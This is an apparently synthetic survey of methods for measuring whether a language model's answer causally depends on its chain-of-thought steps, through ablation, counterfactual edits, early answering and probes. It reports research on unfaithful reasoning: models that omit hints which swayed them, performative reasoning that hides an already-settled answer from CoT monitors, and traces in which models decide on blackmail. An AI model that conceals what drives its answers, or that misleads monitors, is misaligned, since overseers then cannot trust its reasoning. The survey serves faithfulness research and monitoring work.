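# Measuring which parts of a chain of thought a model's answer depends on

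## What it means for an answer to depend on a reasoning step

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Models that write one tend to do better on problems with several stages, and developers now train many models to write at length before answering. Because the text is usually readable English, people treat it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers read it to understand a model, and overseers read it to catch bad behaviour early. Its usefulness for these purposes depends partly on whether the answer would have been different had the text been different.

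One particular chain of thought is a trace. A step is the unit of a trace whose influence someone wants to measure, usually a sentence or a line. Take a small problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 7 pens. How many are left? A model writes three steps:

1. 3 times 12 is 36.
2. So there are 36 pens.
3. 36 minus 7 is 29.

The model then answers 29. All three steps are true and form a valid derivation, but the model may not have used them to reach 29.

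### How a model writes and rereads

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole text so far, including the question, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means joining the new token to the end. Only the text passes from one round to the next. (Working systems keep a cache of earlier computations to save time, but the model could recompute everything in it from the text.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. This person would write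 down intermediate results, leave out most of the working, and perhaps use abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

On this view, reasoning tokens store the state needed for the next round of computation, and they need not explain the earlier rounds. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that writes out the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is computed from all the earlier ones. After writing 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, the program needs all five numbers to get the next one, 42. But the list doesn't explain how it got 42, because it leaves out the arithmetic. A second version could add 10 to each number when storing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would work just as well, but an outsider would misread every number. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment, and Levy and colleagues leave open how far models trained on ordinary language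 depart from ordinary meanings.

It also doesn't show which parts of the stored text a later round uses. The question is still in the context when the model answers, so the model could copy 29 from step 3, subtract 7 from the 36 in step 2, or work out 3 × 12 − 7 afresh and use none of the steps. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) describes two idealised causal structures along these lines, which look identical to a reader. In one, the computation behind a step feeds the later reasoning and the answer. In the other, the model writes the same step, but the answer comes mainly from what came before it.

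In real traces, steps that read alike can differ in how much they affect the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, give two steps from a single trace on a competition geometry problem. Both begin with "Alternatively" and raise the possibility of an earlier mistake. The first did not change the model's probability of reaching its eventual answer. The second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of one point, raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%. Reading a trace does occasionally show that something is missing. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces with wrong results on a counting task, and in 434 of them no reader could derive the number given from the visible reasoning.

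### Three questions under the word faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written explanation matches the process that produced the answer. In practice, people use the word for three questions: whether the text caused the answer, whether it mentions what influenced the answer, and whether it sounds convincing. Many writers call the third plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness. The pens trace, for example, is plausible regardless of what happened inside the model.

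Two studies of hints made it well known that a chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased the prompt, for instance with worked examples whose correct choice always had the same letter. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, while their chains of thought gave other reasons. These earlier models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran hint tests on models trained to reason before answering. In such a test, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe it in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the experimenter asks a question with and without a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", keeps the cases in which the answer switches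 to the hinted one, and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, report that the models Chen, Benton and colleagues tested disclosed the hint in 1–20% of cases.

Later counts of how often models acknowledge hints vary considerably with the model and the text searched. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which a hint swayed one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its visible answer in 55.4% of these cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) used hints towards wrong answers to medical questions and found that Claude 4.1 Opus acknowledged the hint in 51 of 100 responses and ChatGPT 5 in none of 100. Opus gave the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the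 hint.

All these figures concern whether a model mentions a hint, but a model can mention a hint that didn't affect its answer or leave out one that did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked models to explain their answers afterwards. When the hint was a user's opinion, the Claude Opus model used as a reference attributed its verdict to that opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference. A trace can also help cause the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava collected traces that models had written after seeing a professor's hint, none of which mentioned it. When they placed these traces after the question without the hint, the probability of the hinted answer rose. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 40 multiple-choice problems and found that the effect usually grew gradually over the sentences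 of the trace. Measuring reliance means testing whether the reasoning affects the answer, regardless of what it discloses or how persuasive it is.

### Reliance as the result of an intervention

An answer relies causally on a step if changing that step, with a stated rule for everything else, changes the answer or its probability. For an answer a, a question q, a trace r and the same trace r′ with one step changed, the simplest measure is the difference

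P(a | q, r) − P(a | q, r′).

The clause about "everything else" matters because someone who changes step 1 of the pens trace has to decide what happens to steps 2 and 3. That decision can determine whether the answer counts as depending on step 1.

#### Total and direct effect

Suppose step 1 now reads "3 times 12 is 46". If the experimenter leaves steps 2 and 3 in place, the model still reads "36 pens" and "36 minus 7 is 29" after the wrong product, and it will very likely answer 29. The direct effect of a step is its effect on the answer with the later steps held fixed, and here it is about zero. If the experimenter instead deletes steps 2 and 3 and lets the model continue from the altered step, it may well continue with 46 pens and answer 39. The total effect also includes the step's influence through later steps, and here it is large. The two effects are equal only for the last step of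 a trace, since nothing comes between it and the answer. A later section gives the formulas.

A total effect can also be small because the model undoes the edit. It may write "wait, 3 times 12 is 36" and go on to reach 29. Macar and colleagues removed sentences from traces in which models decide to blackmail someone, and found that the removed content often reappeared later in the trace. Every kind of sentence looked about equally important when they resampled each sentence once and let its content return. Sentences that laid out a plan looked more important than the others once they counted only continuations in which the removed content never reappeared.

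Measuring how much a step changes the model's chance of reaching the answer can also miss the importance of a step that the model would have written anyway. If a model gets the pens question right every time, its probability of reaching 29 is close to 1 both before and after step 1, so the step appears to add nothing, although a wrong product in its place might have led to 39. Du and colleagues make this point about Boolean expressions, where computing a subexpression can be logically necessary and still leave the model's chances unchanged. The effect of writing a step is different from the effect of replacing it with another, and it should be clear which one a measure estimates.

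#### Necessity, sufficiency and overdetermination

A step is necessary for an answer if the answer would not have come out without it, and sufficient if putting it in is enough to bring the answer about. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) states the general definitions as probabilities. Let X = 1 mean that the step is present and Y = 1 that the answer is 29, and let the arrow mean setting X by intervention:

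- Probability of necessity: P([X ← 0](Y = 0) | X = 1, Y = 1). The step was there and 29 came out; how likely is it that removing the step would have lost the 29?
- Probability of sufficiency: P([X ← 1](Y = 1) | X = 0, Y = 0). The step was missing and some other answer came out; how likely is it that adding the step would have produced 29?

In most sciences, researchers cannot observe the same case both with and without the cause, and they can often estimate only a range for these probabilities from the data. A model is easier to study because researchers can run it on the text both with and without the reasoning step.

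If we delete step 1 from the finished pens trace, the answer stays at 29 because step 2 repeats step 1's result, 36. If we delete step 2 instead, the answer also stays at 29 because step 1 still supplies the 36. Each step therefore looks unnecessary. This is overdetermination, in which several steps each suffice for the answer, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Someone who tested the steps one at a time would conclude that the model ignored its trace, although it may have used the 36, which was available in both steps. Treating steps 1 and 2 as one unit and deleting them together would remove both copies, but the answer still may not change, because the model can copy the 29 from step 3 or recompute everything from the question.

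Published tests that delete one step at a time have the same weakness. Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models, and also tried each sentence alone. For Kimi-K2.5 on grade-school mathematics, removing a sentence changed the answer only 1.4% of the time, and a single sentence was enough to recover the answer 90.9% of the time. Yet the model scored 96% with a chain of thought and 2% when told to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model needs the structure of a chain but does not need any specific step. However, deletions would also rarely change the answer if it were overdetermined. The jump from 2% with no sentence to 91% with any one sentence is odd, and may be partly due to the direct-answer prompt, although three wordings of that prompt gave equally poor scores.

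Sufficiency is hard to measure on easy questions. If a model answers 29 from the question alone, it would also answer 29 when given only step 2, or only an unrelated sentence. The formal definition then leaves nothing to measure, because the answer is never wrong when the step is missing. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, therefore kept only problems that the model failed at least four times out of five without its trace, which would probably exclude the pens problem. They also removed steps that state the answer or suffice by themselves, since a model can copy "the answer is 29".

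Tests for necessity and sufficiency can give different results for the same step. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test a step twice by shifting the numbers in it, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers shifted too. For step 2 of the pens trace, the first test checks whether changing the step to "so there are 38 pens" lowers the probability of 29 when step 1 still reads 36. If the model relies on step 1, the probability won't change, so step 2 is not necessary. The second test changes step 1 to 38 and checks whether a correct step 2 still leads the model to answer 29. If it does, step 2 is sufficient. Zhao and colleagues found such differences in real traces, so they average the absolute sizes of the two effects into a single score.

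#### Readout and generation

The model writes a reasoning trace during generation, then answers from a finished trace it is given during readout. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) separates these stages formally: the model first draws a trace r from p(r | q, C₁), then an answer a from p(a | q, C₂, r̃), where C₁ and C₂ are the evidence available at each stage and r̃ is the stored trace, which may have been edited. An experimenter can then change what the model reads when it answers without changing what it read while writing the trace.

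A model that copies the stated answer will answer 31 if it is given the finished pens trace with the last line changed to "36 minus 7 is 31". It will also answer 29 if the last line is right and the first two are wrong. Step 1 therefore appears to have no effect at readout, though the model may have needed it to reach 29 while writing the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found this difference between writing and reading a trace in two small Qwen 2.5 models on 200 grade-school problems. When the experimenters stopped a model after its first step and asked for an answer, it got fewer than 5% as many right as with the full trace, so the answer was not there from the start. When given a complete chain to read, the same models mostly followed the stated answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) likewise found, by showing and hiding the final answer in prompts, that performance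 depended far more on its presence than on the reasoning around it. A low score at readout is therefore poor evidence that a model did not use its steps to reach the answer.

When a task is hard to do in one go, a model's answer can depend heavily on the steps it generates. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among invented names. They swapped one intermediate name in the trace for another, cut the text there and let the model continue. In 88.2% of 873 trials, it gave the answer that the swapped name implied. When they left the text unchanged and instead replaced the model's internal activations at the step, the figure was 76.9%. The task is artificial and the model small, but both results rule out a general claim that written steps have no effect on the answer.

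### Four families of method

Ablation removes either selected steps or everything after a certain point, then checks whether the answer changes. Counterfactual editing replaces a step with different text. The new text can be written by hand, by rule or by another model, or resampled from the model under study so that it is something the model would plausibly have written. Causal mediation changes the question, for example by adding a hint, and estimates how much of the resulting change in the answer passes through the chain of thought. Attention methods use attention weights, which are the shares, between 0 and 1, in which a model component draws on each earlier token. These methods either treat the weights as signs of reliance or block them and measure what changes.

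## Choosing the problems, the units and the outcome to measure

Before altering any steps, an experimenter has to decide which questions to ask, where to divide the traces into steps, what to record about the answer and which traces to include in the average. Each of these choices can change the result even when the model stays the same.

### Questions the model cannot answer without a trace

If a model can answer the pens question without a trace, an edit that leaves the answer at 29 is no evidence that the model ignored the edited step. The question-only control checks for this. It is the difference, on the same questions,

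accuracy with the chain − accuracy without the chain.

*The Last Word Often Wins* requires a statistically significant gap between a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought before interpreting the effect of an edit to the chain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 97% with a chain and 6% without. On 60 harder synthetic problems, it scored 18% with a chain and 8% without, a gap that could easily be due to chance with so few problems (p = 0.18). Phi-3-mini scored 80% and 23% on the same 60 problems, so they were usable for testing Phi-3-mini but doubtful for Qwen.

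The control matters mainly when an edit has no effect. If an edit changes the answer to an easy question, the edited text must have influenced the answer, though the model may have been able to answer correctly without that text.

Experimenters have to rerun the control for each model, since a task that once needed written working may not need it now. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers with 98.5% accuracy in the baseline condition. Experimenters also have to say what, if anything, replaces the chain. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with rows of dots and found no gain over leaving it out. Many of the newer models in the 2026 paper did gain from filler, which was the numbers from 1 to 100, so leaving the chain out and replacing it with filler can give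 different baselines.

A model's answers can depend on its chain of thought even when the chain barely changes average accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model that Lanham and colleagues studied scored 42% without a chain and 43% with one, but cutting the chain short changed its answers more there than on six of the seven other tasks. If chains correct ten answers and spoil nine, the number of correct answers rises by only one. It is therefore safer to test each question separately without the chain, as Nikankin and colleagues did when they kept only problems that the model usually failed without it.

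Tasks that a model needs reasoning to do well should pass the control more reliably than others. Du and colleagues cite Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases. The theoretical argument for these tasks is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more successive stages than the layers allow has to pass through written tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formalise this limit as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps.

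*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a task that amounts to tracking an object through a list of rotations and naming its final orientation, one of 60. Small transformers trained to do this with a chain were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. Replacing the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template cut accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give (1.7%). Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored at most 3% without its chain. But with its full chain it scored only 62% on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight, which leaves few correct traces to study.

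Ordinary benchmarks are more mixed. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, four open models still scored 13–33% after He and colleagues erased their chains, and the largest model scored highest. Theory can't replace the control either, because a model may need written steps for a task that a fixed number of layers could in principle handle. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning on three synthetic tasks, and accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. One task was finding the majority in a list, which a very shallow circuit can compute.

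On problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, a step can raise or lower the chance of a correct answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran a model ten times on each of 1,000 problems, picked ten that it solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace from each. Their main results therefore rest on only 20 traces. Du and colleagues found that traces on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the answer's probability, while traces on GSM8K and MATH-500 did so less often. A researcher who used only easy problems could mistake the lower rate for a general fact about the model.

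### Tokens, sentences, lines or paragraphs

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) lists tokens, sentences, paragraphs and divisions made by a language model among the units in use, and describes paragraphs as the most common.

Tokens give the finest detail, but single tokens rarely mean much. Deleting "36" from step 1 of the pens trace leaves "3 times 12 is", which the model would be unlikely to write, and the number still appears in steps 2 and 3. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so testing every token would also take about 29 times as many interventions as testing every sentence.

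Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) offers some evidence on the second point. In the 100 traces it examined, 73.2% of paragraphs and 89.0% of sentences expressed a single kind of mental process. But using sentences raised the average number of units per trace from 112 to 182, and the study kept paragraphs as its default.

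Lines work well as units when the model writes one step per line, as in the pens trace. In other traces, a line break may fall in the middle of a derivation, and then deleting one line leaves half an equation. Splitting at blank lines, as Du and colleagues do, mostly avoids this and gives units close to paragraphs.

Smaller units make overdetermination worse because they more often separate two statements of the same result, such as the 36 in steps 1 and 2 of the pens trace. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), the redundancy score rose from 0.33 for paragraphs to 0.46 for numbered steps and 0.51 for sentences. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 90% of steps could be removed individually without changing the answer, for four models at every difficulty level of MATH-500. However, a judge read the shortened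 trace and supplied the answer, so the figure describes how much text the judge didn't need. The model that wrote the trace may have used far more of it.

Units can also be too large. Treating the whole pens trace as one unit would show whether the answer depended on the trace, but not on which step. A reasonable compromise is to test sentences first, then merge those that state the same result and test them again as one unit. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), lets the user set the units. It removes each unit in turn and runs the model once over the remaining text, so the compute it needs grows in proportion to the number of units. A second version also removes random pairs of units, which could expose duplicates, but the formula it fits adds up separate effects and has no term for two units that can replace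 each other.

### What to record about the answer

Accuracy is the natural outcome to measure for someone who wants to know which steps help a model solve problems. It requires a known right answer, and it doesn't detect changes from one wrong answer to another. If an edit to a trace changes the final answer from 31 to 39 and both are wrong, accuracy is zero both times, although the answer depended on the edited step. Agreement with the original answer detects the change and needs no answer key. Lanham and colleagues used agreement in their tests, and Du and colleagues prefer it for studying faithfulness because it concerns what the model actually did.

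Both outcomes miss smaller shifts when each test records only one answer. For example, an edit that lowers the probability of 29 from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves 29 as the most likely answer. Measuring the probability of the original answer reveals the drop. In a multiple-choice test, the experimenter can read this probability from the model's next-token probabilities. For open answers, experimenters usually estimate it by sampling many continuations and counting how many give the original answer. This introduces sampling error and takes more compute (the worked audit later covers both). The change in this probability when the model adds a step is the step's advantage, which is covered in the section on resampling.

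Wei and colleagues instead use the log probability of the exact text the model originally wrote. This takes one pass and no sampling. But on a log scale, a fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1. The score can also drop when the model gives more probability to another wording of the same answer.

KL divergence takes in every answer at once. If P is the distribution of answers before the edit and Q the distribution after it, then

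D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)],

with the sum over all answers a. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Here are two invented edits to a trace whose original answer was 29:

| | P(29) | P(31) | P(39) | KL from "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | |
| After edit 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.87 |
| After edit 2 | 0.25 | 0.735 | 0.015 | 0.14 |

For edit 1, the term for 29 is zero and the other two terms sum to 0.49 ln 49 − 0.01 ln 49 ≈ 1.87. This KL divergence is large even though the probability of 29 hasn't changed and 29 is still the most likely answer. Edit 2 halves the probability of 29 and makes 31 the most likely answer, but its KL divergence is about thirteen times smaller.

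Du and colleagues make this objection to the KL measure in *Thought Anchors*, and add that KL doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it. The formula also divides by zero if an answer appears in the samples before the edit but never after it, so the experimenter has to smooth the counts. KL is still useful for finding steps that redirect the reasoning in any way, including from one wrong answer to another. But the probability of the original answer is a better outcome for testing whether that answer relied on a step.

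### Correct answers only, or all of them

Some studies measure reliance only on problems that the model got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how much this changes the score. Let C = 1 if the model's original answer is correct, and A = 1 if its answer changes appropriately after an edit, which they call compliance. Over all problems the compliance rate is E[A], and among correctly answered problems it is E[AC] / E[C]. The gap between the two is

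Δ = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The last step uses the definition of covariance and E[C] = P(C = 1), so the result requires no assumption about how the model works.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and complies on 48 of those (80%) and on 20 of the other 40 (50%). Compliance is then 68% over all problems but 80% if we select only the problems the model got right, a gap of 12 points. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and 0.072 / 0.60 = 0.12. The gap is zero if every answer is correct or if compliance and correctness are uncorrelated, and negative if the model complies more often on problems it got wrong.

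To measure the gap in practice, Pan and Pan generated arithmetic problems in which each value depends on earlier ones. They then fixed one intermediate value at a new number and had a program compute what the answer should become. This made it possible to score compliance on every problem, including those the model had originally got wrong. The gap was positive for all four models that made errors:

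| Model | Problems | Compliance, all | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

Difficulty may explain part of the gap, since a model may both fail and ignore edits more often on hard problems. Differences in the number of editable operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to difficulty. Compliance was 92% with one operation, fell to 32% with seven and rose to 55% with eleven. The rest of the gap has no established explanation.

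The results show that selection can inflate a compliance score. But the edit in this experiment changed the problem statement, and the model then wrote a new trace, so the size of the inflation could be quite different for edits to a model's own reasoning.

Pan and Pan also reviewed 18 papers and found several selection rules, but did not try to estimate how common the practice is. Lanham and colleagues used all the traces they collected. Bogdan and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect traces in their main analysis but kept only correct ones in another analysis, which used the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Other papers kept cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, or cases in which a hint changed the answer.

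Pan and Pan recommend using every trace when the edit can be scored on every problem. In natural-language tasks, the right answer after an edit often can't be determined, but a study can measure agreement with the original answer, or that answer's probability, without knowing the right one. The algebra holds for these outcomes too, with A as the score for each problem, so a study can report the average over all traces beside the average over correct ones. The algebra also holds for the question-only control. Keeping only questions that the model fails without its trace will probably raise the measured reliance, and the score will describe those questions rather than everything people ask the model.

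## Cutting the chain short to find where the answer settles

Early answering means interrupting a trace and making the model answer at once. Repeating this after every step produces a curve that shows when the final answer became available. The experimenter doesn't have to write any replacement text, which makes this one of the easiest interventions to run. The procedure is:

1. Let the model finish its trace and record its final answer, a.
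2. Cut the trace after each step in turn, and once before the first step. A trace of n steps gives n + 1 versions.
3. Close the thinking text after each cut and append a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. Record the model's answer, or the probability it gives to a.
5. Plot the result against the number of steps kept.

If q is the question, r<sub>1</sub> … r<sub>i</sub> are the first i steps and s is the cue, the height of the curve after i steps is

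f<sub>i</sub> = P(a | q, r<sub>1</sub> … r<sub>i</sub>, s).

The first point, f<sub>0</sub>, is the question-only control from the previous section.

For open-ended answers, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, let the model write out each forced answer and used a program to match equivalent answers, such as 3/2 and 1.5. They measured confidence from the answer's first token, which fails when different answers share that token, as 49 and 420 can. They discarded traces with this problem, which were about 9% of traces on average but 57% of one model's traces on AIME 2025.

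The experimenter also has to define "settled". *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the first step at which the forced answer matches the final one, and reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after that step. But a model may drop that answer and return to it later. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts an answer as settled only if it remains the top answer at every later checkpoint.

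### Reading the curve

Here are three invented curves for the pens trace:

| Probability of 29 after | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradual | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Sudden | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The flat curve means the model could already answer from the question. Researchers often call such reasoning post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was fixed, but a flat curve is weak evidence for that. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model may have considered alternatives and then reaffirmed its first choice.

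A gradual curve suggests that several steps each contributed to the answer. However, published curves are usually averages over many traces, and averaging can hide jumps. For example, averaging three traces that jump from 0.10 to 0.95 after steps 1, 2 and 3 respectively would produce the gradual row above.

When the curve jumps at one step, that step may have produced the answer or merely stated it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found many late jumps in confidence, often at the very last step, in distilled models, which developers train on traces written by a stronger model. Across five sets of mostly commonsense and analytical questions, these models changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for the other models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the jumps at the last step as a sign that the model needed the whole chain, but the models could also have copied an answer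 stated in that step, like the small models in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

### Early results and the effect of model size

Lanham and colleagues made early answering a standard test in 2023. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. They cut the chains short and checked after each cut whether the model gave the same answer as with the complete chain.

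"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" summarises each task by the area over a curve. The curve plots the percentage of answers that match the full-chain answer against the fraction of the chain the model was given, and the area over it is the area between the curve and a line at 100%. Suppose 40% of answers match with none of a three-step chain, 40% after one step, 70% after two and 100% after three. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.6 under the curve and 0.4 over it. A larger area over the curve means the answers depended more on the later text.

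| Task | Area over the curve |
|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. As with LogiQA, the chain could affect answers without improving accuracy. The chain lowered accuracy by almost five points on HellaSwag and raised it by almost four on MMLU, yet the two tasks had the same area.

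To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used only the first point of the curve, comparing answers with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less, and all models changed them less on easier sums. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning.

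*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size comparison with three families of open models and found a similar trend in some of them. But weak models often favour one answer letter whatever the question, so they give the same answer with and without a chain and appear to ignore it. To correct for this, the researchers divided the rate of unchanged answers by the rate at which the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The corrected score followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, against 0.025 before the correction), and they doubt that it measures faithfulness.

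The correction itself probably produces part of that correlation. When the options are reordered, an accurate model follows the right option to its new letter, so on four-option questions it keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time. Dividing by this small number raises its score. Still, the simplest explanation of the size trend is that larger models know more answers without writing any reasoning. If so, the trend depends on how hard the task is for each model, and is only weak evidence of how a large model treats its reasoning on problems it finds hard.

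### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues applied early answering to much longer traces from three open models on four problem sets: two of mathematics problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions. To keep only traces in which the chain mattered, they dropped those where the model was right without a chain and those where the full chain raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

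They call the step with the largest single rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

i* = the i that maximises p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i−1</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the model's confidence when forced to answer after i sentences. Every trace has a largest rise, so the definition alone doesn't show that answers settle suddenly. The better evidence is that in 3,119 traces by gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset.

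Before the boundary, the model was sometimes confident in an answer that it later replaced. Traces with such temporary answers were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). After the boundary, the probability of the final answer stayed high, even though sentences began with "wait" and "but" about as often as before. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. Across all traces, however, they checked only that confidence stayed above the midpoint between its values with no chain and with the full chain, so it could still have changed considerably.

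They also tested the boundary by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The design favours the boundary, because the model could still read the correct earlier numbers when the later ones were altered, but had no clean copy when the earlier ones were altered. Altering half of the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model did not ignore the later text.

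Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes on MATH-500 traces. These small classifiers use a model's internal activations to predict whether it has no guess, a temporary guess or its final answer. On held-out traces, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the point where the model reached its final answer on time or within about two sentences in 92% of cases, and too early in 6%.

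Stopping the model when the probe fires shortened the chain by a median of 55% in the best case across models and datasets, which was Gemma 4 on MATH-500. In that case, the probe fired too early in 16% of traces and never fired in 25%. For gpt-oss-20b on the same problems, stopping quickly saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full-chain accuracy, while waiting for five "final answer" signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

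### Answers that settle before the text says so

An answer may be available well before a reader could find it in the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final choice with a probe, with a forced answer, and with a monitor, a second language model that read the text so far and predicted which option the first model was leaning towards. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in its answer but the text doesn't reveal this.

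On MMLU, where many questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which forced-answer accuracy and monitor accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS the contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker, with differences of 0.334 and 0.185.

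In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU (41%), the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% from beginning to end. The same was true of 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces (24%). The measured gap between when the model settles on an answer and when its text reveals that answer depends partly on the monitor, though. The monitor was instructed to treat a discussion of the options as neutral and to decline to answer when in doubt, and one more willing to guess would have found the answer sooner.

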